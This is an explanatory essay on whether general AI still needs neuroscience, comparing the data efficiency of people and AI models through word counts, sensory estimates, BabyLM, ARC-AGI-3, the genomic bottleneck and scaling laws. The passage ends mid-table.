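# Could AI still need the brain? Data efficiency, continual learning and the order of technologies

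## Why was general AI once expected to come from studying the brain, and why is that idea back?

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do, or quickly learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The human brain is the only system so far that can do all of this. Several well-known forecasters of the 2000s and 2010s expected engineers to build general AI either by working out how the brain thinks or by copying a brain into a computer. Large neural networks have since become much more capable without either. But people still learn from far less data than these networks do, keep learning all their lives, and learn much of what they know about the world by acting in it. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers see these differences as a sign that the brain will matter to AI again.

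### The older expectation

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its boldest form. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, split the problem into hardware and software. Hardware was mostly a matter of waiting: he expected supercomputers with enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers with the same power by about 2020. For the software he turned to the brain, in a chapter subtitled "How to Reverse Engineer the Human Brain". (To reverse-engineer a device is to take a finished one apart and work out its principles.)

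His argument rested on progress in brain scanning. He estimated that the resolution of scanners was doubling every year, and researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected them to understand all the regions in detail within two decades. Effective software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s, and by the end of that decade a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. After the book came out, he told Computerworld that getting from data on a brain region to a detailed mathematical model of it was a fairly quick step.

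Kurzweil's two decades have passed. They produced machines that write essays and pass bar exams, but not the understanding of the brain he expected. Adam Marblestone, who once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no one knows what the cortex, the brain's layered outer sheet, is learning to predict (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*).

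A second version of the idea, whole brain emulation, requires much less understanding. It means running a detailed software copy of a particular brain, so that the copy behaves as the original would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for doing this, written after a workshop in Oxford. It would require scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scans into a model, and running the model on a large enough computer. The scans would yield a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections, and the modellers would add rules for how each type of neuron and synapse responds to signals.

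Sandberg and Bostrom argued that a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change would be enough to build a working copy. Intelligence would emerge from the parts even if the experimenters couldn't explain it, and nobody would need to know why a piece of cortex has the layout it has. They added that some functional understanding is necessary, at least to recognise which data matter and to test whether the copy works.

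The scheme also assumes what they called scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the finer workings of the brain make no difference to what it does. A computer has this property, since a programmer can follow the bits and ignore the electric currents. If the brain lacks it at every level, emulation is infeasible. Participants in an informal poll at the workshop put the likely level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells, which would require scans with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

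One of their reasons for taking emulation seriously, which seems strange today, was that it had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody could clearly measure how far AI was from success.

By 2014 brain research had become one of several proposed routes to greater-than-human intelligence. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) considered how machines or people might far exceed present human intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of his argument for an online reading group, lists five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, better biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Designers on the AI path might also copy the brain to varying degrees.

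In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for the news site The Conversation, Bostrom described such a hybrid. He thought a full understanding of the brain was a very long way off, but that programmers might learn enough of its basic principles to build a "neuromorphic" AI, which would use elements from biology without the messy detail. The alternatives were a mathematical approach that starts from first principles and a brute-force approach that relies on computing power. He did not claim to know which would succeed first. His book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), draws a comparison with flight and fire. The first working aeroplanes did not flap their wings, but people first mastered combustion by copying natural fires. Bostrom left open whether machine intelligence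 would be more like flight or fire.

Whole brain emulation, the copying of brains, seems to have been the hope of futurists and researchers with a special interest in general AI more than of the field's leading names. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let respondents choose more than one. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of the participants from conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, while nobody did in the group drawn from the 100 most-cited authors in AI. These figures cover only emulation, so respondents may still have had considerable hope that neuroscience would help in less direct ways.

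### What happened instead

In his survey of the AI of his day, Bostrom describes how translation programs came to rely on data instead of a theory of language, a small example of the approach that later prevailed. Early programs used grammars that linguists wrote by hand. Newer ones extracted statistical patterns from large collections of text in two languages, so their programmers no longer had to speak either. The large language models of the following decade also relied on data instead of theory, on a far larger scale.

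Such a model is a neural network, a program with many layers of simple units in which a number sets the strength of each connection. These numbers, called weights or parameters, store what the network has learned. Developers feed the model text split into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of data. For example, a model trained on many sentences about Paris learns to complete "The capital of France is" correctly, though nobody entered that fact.

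After pretraining, models practice particular tasks. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) describes the usual method, a type of reinforcement learning (learning from reward). The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones are good, and further training makes similar attempts more likely. Human experts also write worked examples for each skill, in an industry that Patel estimates at billions of dollars a year.

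None of this requires knowing how a brain does it. The idea of a network of simple units is loosely borrowed from biology, but developers used other guides, including scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. A company can use such a formula to estimate from small, cheap models how well a much larger one will perform.

The method achieved a lot. *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, an essay in The Transmitter that argues for more neuroscience in AI, credits current systems with writing complex computer programs, doing well in advanced physics tests and proving mathematical theorems. Patel is unenthusiastic about the way these models learn, but he too takes AI companies' revenue in 2026 as evidence that training them on common office tasks is enormously valuable.

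### Why the brain is back in the discussion

The present complaint concerns how these systems learn, more than what they can do once somebody has trained them. It has three parts.

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel's example is a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Language models take in several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever hears or reads. Patel doubts that training has become much more efficient in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly broadened and improved the data.

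Continual learning means learning new things one after another, during use, without losing what was learned before. A nurse who moves to a new ward picks up its routines in a few weeks and can still take blood pressure. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of old skills when they train on new material. In-context learning is a partial substitute for continual learning, in which a model adapts to examples or instructions in its current input without changing its weights. If a user defines three made-up words at the start of a conversation, the model can use them correctly in its replies, but its weights do not store the definitions.

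The last part concerns action. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee, for example, expects it to spill if they turn too sharply. Kurzweil was describing this ability in 2005 when he listed mental "what-if" experiments among the key strengths of human intelligence. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns from reward and uses a world model to plan or practise. A robot might try a hundred ways of gripping a mug in its predictions before it moves its arm.

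The Transmitter's essay was written when GPT-4 was considered state of the art, and some of its examples are dated, but it lists similar weaknesses in AI: moving around the physical world, planning over several time scales, and learning from modest amounts of data. It belongs to the field of NeuroAI, which uses findings about brains to design AI, and AI to study brains. The essay argues that reverse-engineering the brain is "the most natural strategy" for building a machine that can do any task a human can.

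Marblestone's more specific hunch is that machine learning favours mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next token, while evolution may have equipped the brain with many specialised ones that switch on in different areas and at different ages. He argues more confidently for better neuroscience tools, because he doubts that clever people will settle the question just by thinking about it.

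This argument differs from Kurzweil's. He needed the brain as a source of software that nobody knew how to write. Today's advocates point to things that working AI software does badly, so they also have to explain why the engineers who built it won't fix those things without drawing on the brain.

### What "the brain route" can mean

Someone who says that AI still needs the brain may mean any of three projects, which require very different things from neuroscience. Daniel Eth, then an applied physicist at Yale, proposed a similar division in 2017: AI built from the ground up, AI based loosely on the principles of the brain, and the emulation of a particular brain. His middle category is too broad for questions of timing, because it covers both a designer who takes one useful trick from vision research and a project that cannot start until someone has explained how the brain learns.

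The modest project is to borrow ideas from the brain, which can go on for decades while most of the brain is still not understood. Marblestone mentions a colleague, Joel Dapello, who placed a model of the early visual cortex at the front of an image-recognition network and improved it somewhat. He also describes plans, based on the work of the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, for vision systems with built-in assumptions about objects, such as that they are bounded by surfaces. Such an assumption is called a prior, or inductive bias, meaning something a learner assumes or favours before it sees the data for a new task. A good prior reduces the amount of training a system needs.

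A much larger project would build AI on a detailed account of how the brain learns. The account would have to cover the rule by which connections change, the signals that determine what each area learns, and the wiring between areas. The difficulty, according to Marblestone, is that ignorance about one of these makes it hard to test ideas about the others. The result would be a new system that works on the brain's principles, not a copy of any individual's brain.

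Copying a brain in software is emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom described it, with a great deal of measurement and comparatively little theory.

A neuroscience-first ordering is a forecast in which understanding or copying the brain comes before general AI. Both the worked-out account and emulation qualify if they arrive before some other method has produced general AI. Borrowing does not, because neuroscience then supplies only a few parts for a machine that machine learning builds. Enough borrowed parts would begin to add up to an account, so the test is whether general AI had to wait for the neuroscience. Work on emulation could also turn into borrowing. Bostrom thought it would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude copy of a mind.

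### The argument in five links

The modern case for a neuroscience-first ordering is seldom set out in full. It needs five claims:

1. A gap exists. On a fair comparison, people learn from less data than AI systems, keep learning better, or form better models of the world. What counts as fair is in dispute, above all whether evolution amounts to a kind of pretraining for the brain. Patel thinks it does not.
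2. The gap matters. An AI system that learns wastefully may still be worth building, because its owner trains it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The claim therefore has to be that some of the work in general AI's remit stays out of reach for such a system.
3. Machine learning alone will not close it. This has to hold against human engineers and against their machines as well. As Patel describes the AI companies' plan, they mean to automate AI research first and then leave the problem of sample efficiency to the automated researchers.
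4. Neuroscience can close it. The brain must contain a solution that works outside the brain, and neuroscientists must be able to find it.
5. It can do so in time, which means before another method gets to general AI.

Neuroscience could be useful to AI even if machine learning would have succeeded without it. But all five claims must be true for an understanding of the brain to come first and lead to general AI. If, for illustration, each claim has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%.

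Emulation fits the chain less well. Its builders would not have to identify what AI lacks or find a principle that transfers, because a faithful copy of a brain would learn the way the brain does. But they would need scanning, modelling and computing to mature while progress in AI was slow, for whatever reason. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom named artificial intelligence as a technology that might overtake emulation.

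## How much less data do people need than AI systems?

The usual way to measure the gap is to count words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 15 waking hours a day, that comes to 30,000 words a day, 11 million a year, and roughly 200 million by age 18.

Some developers publish the size of their training sets. Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Alibaba's Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. If each token counts as a word, these models trained on between 75,000 and 200,000 times as much language as an 18-year-old has taken in. The companies behind the most capable models mostly keep their figures secret. Patel estimates that those models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference from a person close to a million-fold. A million-fold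 difference would require 200 trillion tokens, which is in the upper part of his range. At 10 trillion tokens, the ratio is 50,000.

The number of words people encounter is uncertain too. Frank (2023), a psychologist at Stanford, set rough bounds on it in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* by extrapolating from samples of the speech around children. Frank took a million words a month as a soft upper limit. Someone who hears that much and also reads two or three books a week for most of their youth might reach 400 million words by age 20. A child in a home with little talk may hear only 100,000 words a month and, without reading, would reach about 30 million by the same age.

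The table gives the size of a training set as a multiple of one person's language input.

| Words a person takes in by early adulthood | 15 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (little talk, no reading) | 500,000 | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| 200 million (2,000 words an hour) | 75,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| 400 million (much talk, constant reading) | 37,500 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

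Tokens are somewhat shorter than words, so the true ratios are perhaps a quarter lower. The choice of which person and model to compare matters far more, changing the ratio by a factor of nearly 200.

Frank's own estimate of the gap was smaller, at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He was comparing people with GPT-3, which trained on 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model that trained on about a trillion. Llama 4 Scout's training set is 40 times the size of Chinchilla's. The gap has grown because developers have trained models on more text.

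Comparing the total data used by people and AI systems has a weakness, because sample efficiency is the amount of data needed to reach a given level of skill, and the two reach different levels. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law and organic chemistry, which no 18-year-old can do. Its developer also keeps adding text for as long as the model improves at something. The size of the training set is therefore a poor guide to how much text the model needed for any one skill. A better measurement has to hold either the skill or the data constant.

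### Counting what the senses take in

Children learn from much more than words. In a 2024 talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a child takes in about 1,150 terabytes of data through its eyes in its first four years. He assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, and 16,000 waking hours. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes. By this estimate, a four-year-old has taken in more than 50 times as much data as a large language model.

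LeCun's figure of 10 bytes (80 bits) a second for each optic nerve fibre is too high. In 2006 Koch and colleagues measured how much information guinea-pig retinal cells send, and estimated that a human eye transmits about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million fibres, or about 10 bits a second per fibre. Both eyes see largely the same scene, so the second eye adds only perhaps a fifth to the total. A child therefore receives about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 quadrillion bits over the 200 million seconds spent awake before the age of 12.

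The text needs a similar correction. English is fairly predictable, and a token that takes up 16 bits in storage carries only about 4 bits of information. A training set of 40 trillion tokens therefore holds about 160 trillion bits, and a 12-year-old's visual input is about 15 times larger. (If we leave the text at its full storage size, the factor falls to about 4.)

This probably doesn't cancel the gap in words, because bits measure how unpredictable a signal is, and much that is unpredictable is useless to a learner. An hour of random static on a screen contains more bits than an hour of film. Much of what a child sees is the same kitchen and the same few faces, whereas people write text to tell each other something.

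Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory experience by adulthood. Llama 4 Scout's training set is somewhere between a hundred and a few thousand times larger. So a childhood can look much larger or much smaller than a training set, depending on the unit.

Measured in bits, vision makes up nearly all of the brain's sensory input, yet people who are born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. This is the best evidence against relying on bits of sensory input to compare people with AI systems. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, and this is enough for them too. A full count of AI training data would also have to include the images and video that many current models train on.

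### Models that get a child's ration of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) explains the limit by noting that children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more and still do worse than people on many tests.

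The organisers supply a standard collection of text, though entrants may replace it with their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a quarter of the collection comes from transcripts of conversations with children, and that the rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles, everyday dialogue and an encyclopaedia in simple English.

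A model can also go over its text repeatedly, which a child can't do with speech. The organisers have limited this since 2025. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) calls hundreds of repetitions developmentally implausible, and the official ranking allows about ten passes. Ten passes still let a model process a billion words, five times as many as Patel's 18-year-old has heard and read.

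The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one detail, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks", and the model scores a point if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the results of several years. The best model in the comparison was GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and the combined judgement of 20 people scores 96%.

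Language models can learn most everyday grammar from as many words as a child encounters. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which had trained on far more text. Wilcox (2025) concluded similarly from the first challenge that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that plausibly resembles human learning. As recently as 2023, Frank wrote that models trained on so little text produced incoherent "autocomplete" at best.

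Only about a tenth of the training text for GPT-BERT's winning entry was speech to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model, so GPT-BERT's score may partly reflect what that model had learned from far more data.

The small models do much worse on constructions that rarely come up in speech to children. One example is turning a statement such as "The boy who is tall is hungry" into a question, which requires moving the second "is" to the front rather than the first. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on under 100 million words hardly beat chance at such questions, whatever kind of text they were trained on. Going from 10 million words to 50 million did not help. Bazin and colleagues also cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

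Models with so little training also lack in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test them by giving them tasks directly in their input, but found that the models could not do this reliably. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is roughly 12 to 25 times the language input of an 18-year-old, a far smaller ratio than those in the table. But a model that has just developed the mechanism may not learn from its input as well as a child learns a new game. Choshen and colleagues still list in-context learning with so little training as an open problem.

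Askari and colleagues tested small models on the unspoken rules of conversation, for example that a reply should be relevant and say as much as the listener needs. Charpentier and colleagues report that, in these tests, models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.

Progress has been uneven. In the 100-million-word track of 2025, the best new model averaged 39.0 across all tests, below the 43.5 of a GPT-BERT model the organisers had trained for comparison. In the 10-million-word track, new entries did beat the older models. Pictures have not helped so far, although Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the form in which entrants received the images was a handicap. The 2026 workshop is scheduled for late October.

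### Is the driving comparison fair?

The best-known example outside language is the teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles of practice. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, more than 300,000 times as far. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with the company's supervised self-driving system, almost 17 million times as far as the teenager.

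These ratios leave out everything the teenager learned before the first lesson. Sixteen years of walking, cycling and watching traffic from the back seat have taught them how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. Patel accepts this but says the gap is still at least three to four orders of magnitude, even counting all 16 years. At 15 waking hours a day, 16 years amount to about 88,000 hours. Driving Tesla's miles at the same 30 miles an hour would take about 330 million hours, or 3,800 times as long, which fits his claim. Driving Waymo's would take 6.7 million hours, only 76 times as long. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and including those would raise the ratio.

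Fleet mileage is a poor measure of how much data a self-driving system has learned from, because the total includes every mile the cars drive themselves, whether or not engineers use the recordings for training. The required skill also differs, since a teenager with 20 hours of practice is still a risky driver, and a company that wants to remove the driver needs a system that drives much better than that.

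A fair test would give one general learning program the equivalent of 16 years of video, games and physical experience, and then 20 hours at the wheel. Nobody has demonstrated a program that could learn to drive this way. Such a program would probably have been a much easier way to build a self-driving car than the approach Waymo and Tesla took. The driving example is therefore good evidence that people can do something current systems can't, but we can't use fleet mileage to work out how many times less data people need.

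Patel's robot example has a similar problem. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and their robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. The person's success shows that the arm can do useful work, but not how much of the skill came from a lifetime of using hands.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

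ARC-AGI-3 is a standard test of learning on a much shorter timescale. A system has to explore unfamiliar games without instructions and work out their rules and goals (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, compares how many actions the system takes with how many people take. Even an action that achieves nothing may reveal a rule, so the count measures how much experience the player needs.

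The latest results look very different from the word counts. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model OpenAI released in September 2026 scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. These comparisons presumably refer to the runs that scored 99.9%.

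The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember between them. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. If the model has spent several moves working out that a blue tile opens a door, it can continue from that reasoning with the adapter, but in the standard harness it has only what it wrote in its notes.

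OpenAI had complained about the official ARC-AGI-3 test set-up before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. The official set-up had discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, and Sol had scored only 7.8%, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up without company-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly.

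Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage did this, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison. That is the right way to compare the two models, but the 99.9% score may be more relevant for comparing Astra with people, because a human player also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago.

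Both scores come from small, closed puzzle worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. The test doesn't cover learning in places where the rules are vague and other people react, which people also have to do. TNW reports that ARC Prize itself has said it does not claim Astra is general AI.

The result also doesn't narrow the gap in training data. Astra can work out a game's rules quickly because of an enormous amount of earlier training, which the count of actions leaves out, much as the 20 hours of driving practice leave out the teenager's childhood. It learns the rules through in-context learning, so unless someone saves its notes, it can't use what it learned in the next session.

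Teaching a trained model something permanently still takes a lot of data. Patel points out that AI companies need at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors.

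## What explains the difference in data needs?

Most explanations of the gap involve one of four factors: evolution, earlier experience, the size of the brain, or the way it learns. Each might account for part of the difference, but they have different consequences for neuroscience. If people need less data because their brains are larger, engineers can build larger networks, but if the reason is that the brain has a better way of learning, engineers would need a method they don't have.

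### Did evolution do the pretraining?

A language model starts training with random weights, while a baby is born with a brain refined by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If evolution counts as training, the words a person hears and reads are only the last stage of a very long training run, and it is unfair to compare them with everything a model trains on.

Nearly all of evolution's contribution has to reach the baby through the genome, which is small. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and takes two bits to record, so the total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a figure of 3 gigabytes, which is the size if each base pair is stored as a full byte. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins, and the genome has to cover the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

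In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compared how much information the genome can hold with how much would be needed to specify the brain's wiring. He assumed 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 million billion bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list would still leave out the strength of each connection.

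Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, has a genome large enough to specify every connection. A mammal's genome is too small for that, so it has to contain rules for growing the wiring. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

But a short rule can't produce arbitrary detail. The weights of a language model store a vast number of unrelated facts, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of ethanol, that no short rule would generate. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, over a thousand times the size of the genome. The program that trains a model is tiny by comparison. So the genome has room for a way of learning, a plan of the brain's areas and many instincts, but not for anything like the contents of a pretrained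 language model.

Zador attributes much of the difference to instinct. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. He concludes that animals function so well so early mainly because of inherited wiring, not an undiscovered learning method. The Transmitter's essay extends this argument to people and offers the genomic bottleneck as the reason a toddler needs so much less data than GPT-4.

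That extension is harder to defend. Zador himself calls humans an outlier, because we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Inherited wiring may well give a child a head start with faces or speech, but programming and driving are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically.

Zador and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while a much smaller network, the "genome", learned to generate its weights. The genome took labels for two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. With a genome 322 times smaller, the larger network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. With a genome 1,038 times smaller,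 it still got 79% right. On a harder set of colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

So a compact genome can pass on a skill, but the networks that started with this skill learned no faster than networks with random weights. They only started further along the same learning curve. When Shuvaev and colleagues moved the digit network on to pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from nothing. Passing on only the early layers of the photograph network did speed up the learning of house numbers. These are small networks and simple tasks, and the compression is hundreds of times weaker than the brain would need. Still, the inherited weights mostly did not help the networks learn new things faster, which is the result that matters most for data efficiency.

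Patel thinks evolution found something like the settings and objectives of a training run, while the equivalent of training the weights happens during a person's lifetime. If he is right, evolution mainly gave people a good way to learn, so explaining the difference in data needs by evolution is a version of the claim that the brain has a better learning algorithm.

### How much do people bring from earlier experience?

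An adult playing an unfamiliar video game already knows a great deal about it, such as that keys open doors, spikes hurt and ladders lead somewhere. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple game where the player must fetch a key and reach a door, then redrew it to remove familiar cues while keeping the layout and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

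| What the redrawn game hid or changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| What each object is (plain coloured blocks) | 4.3 minutes |
| Which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| What each object is, with misleading pictures (enemies look like coins) | 6.1 minutes |
| Which surfaces are usable, and which of them are alike | 7.6 minutes |
| What each object is, and where the objects are (decoy blocks everywhere) | 7.7 minutes |
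| All of these visual cues together | 20 minutes |

The most general knowledge mattered most. Players coped fairly well without knowing that a particular block was a key, but they struggled when they couldn't tell objects from background or assume that things which look alike behave alike. In the hardest version they wandered almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. So many people gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. Some who finished said they managed only by memorising the route.

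Dubey and colleagues also ran a learning program on a smaller game. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to it, because it had never relied on such knowledge. (It did need nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a preference for repeated visual patterns built in.)

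Priors explain much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, while the program needed about 4 million, or roughly 1,300 times as many. Masking every visual cue slowed people down 11-fold in the larger game. If it slowed them as much in the smaller one, the program would still need about 120 times as many actions as they did. We can't attribute that whole gap to people having a better learning algorithm, because players of the masked game still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left, and because the program was a 2018 design.

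In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) ran the opposite experiment by giving a machine the priors. Their agent, EMPA, starts out assuming that the world contains objects, causes, goals and other agents. It generates possible sets of rules for a game, keeps those that best explain what it has seen, and plans by simulating moves under the most probable set. It also seeks out informative events, so if it has never seen the player touch a green block, it plans to touch one.

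Researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They measured efficiency by combining the share of levels a player won with the number of steps it took. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, higher or lower, on 79 of the 90 games. People were more than 100 times as efficient as a standard deep reinforcement learning program on 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times as efficient on 22.

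So a machine with the right priors can learn a new game about as fast as a person, without any discovery in neuroscience. But EMPA's priors are closely matched to these games. It receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to interpret images. It also writes its rulebooks in a subset of the language the designers used to describe the games. That still leaves an enormous number of possible rulebooks, but the true one is guaranteed to be among them, and there is no such guarantee in an ordinary kitchen. Tsividis and colleagues add that the deep learning programs were not designed to learn quickly. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, when those programs were still choosing actions at random.

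### Why do well-prepared models still need so many examples?

Pretraining gives a language model its own priors, and during in-context learning they work as this explanation predicts. For example, a model that has read a great deal of code can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its manual once.

Patel argues that priors don't fully explain the gap, because even pretrained models are very slow to learn new skills through lasting changes to their weights. For each skill, he says, they need far more problems than a student would and far more attempts at each problem. If a lack of prior knowledge were the full explanation, the gap should have narrowed once models had been trained on most of the internet.

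Companies ask more of a model than a teacher asks of a beginner. They want it to handle thousands of variants of a task reliably for millions of customers, which accounts for some of the extra data. Text may also give a model the wrong priors, while a child may get better ones from seeing and handling things. People often make the gap disappear simply by counting sensory data as part of a person's training.

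People born blind are evidence against the version of this argument that rests on the volume of data. They receive roughly a hundredth of the usual sensory data as they grow up, yet their general intelligence is no lower. The same cut in a language model's data would, by one recent estimate, multiply the part of its error that comes from limited training by more than five.

Many deafblind people take in language mainly through touch. Helen Keller did so from the age of six and later earned a university degree. This evidence is more limited, because she could see and hear for her first 19 months and few people have been completely deaf and blind from birth, but it also indicates that a large volume of sensory data isn't what makes people intelligent.

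Some sensory experience may still be essential. A blind child learns by touch that a cup has an inside, and a few thousand such encounters may teach more than years of video. But then explaining the difference in data needs would require explaining how the brain learns so much from each encounter.

### Is the brain simply bigger?

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that the largest AI models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is comparable to a parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. Larger networks learn more from the same amount of text, so size could explain some of the difference in data needs.

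A scaling law can estimate how much. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to over 400 training runs. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model they built with its help:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's error in predicting new text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, a and b are constants estimated from training runs. The middle term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the last term is the error due to limited data.

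Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computing power. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so doubling the model means halving the data. The best balance is the point at which making the model 1% larger would help exactly as much as adding 1% more data:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At that point the size term is b/a times the data term, so the two add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term alone can rise to that total before the model is any worse than before. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that gives the same error, then

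B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

and the saving in data is

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The answer depends only on the two exponents. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated them after finding that the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted them to a different collection of text, with the two exponents set equal. The last column of the table gives the saving from a model 20 times larger, where 20 is Patel's ratio of synapses to parameters.

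| Constants from | a | b | Saving with unlimited parameters | Saving with 20 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
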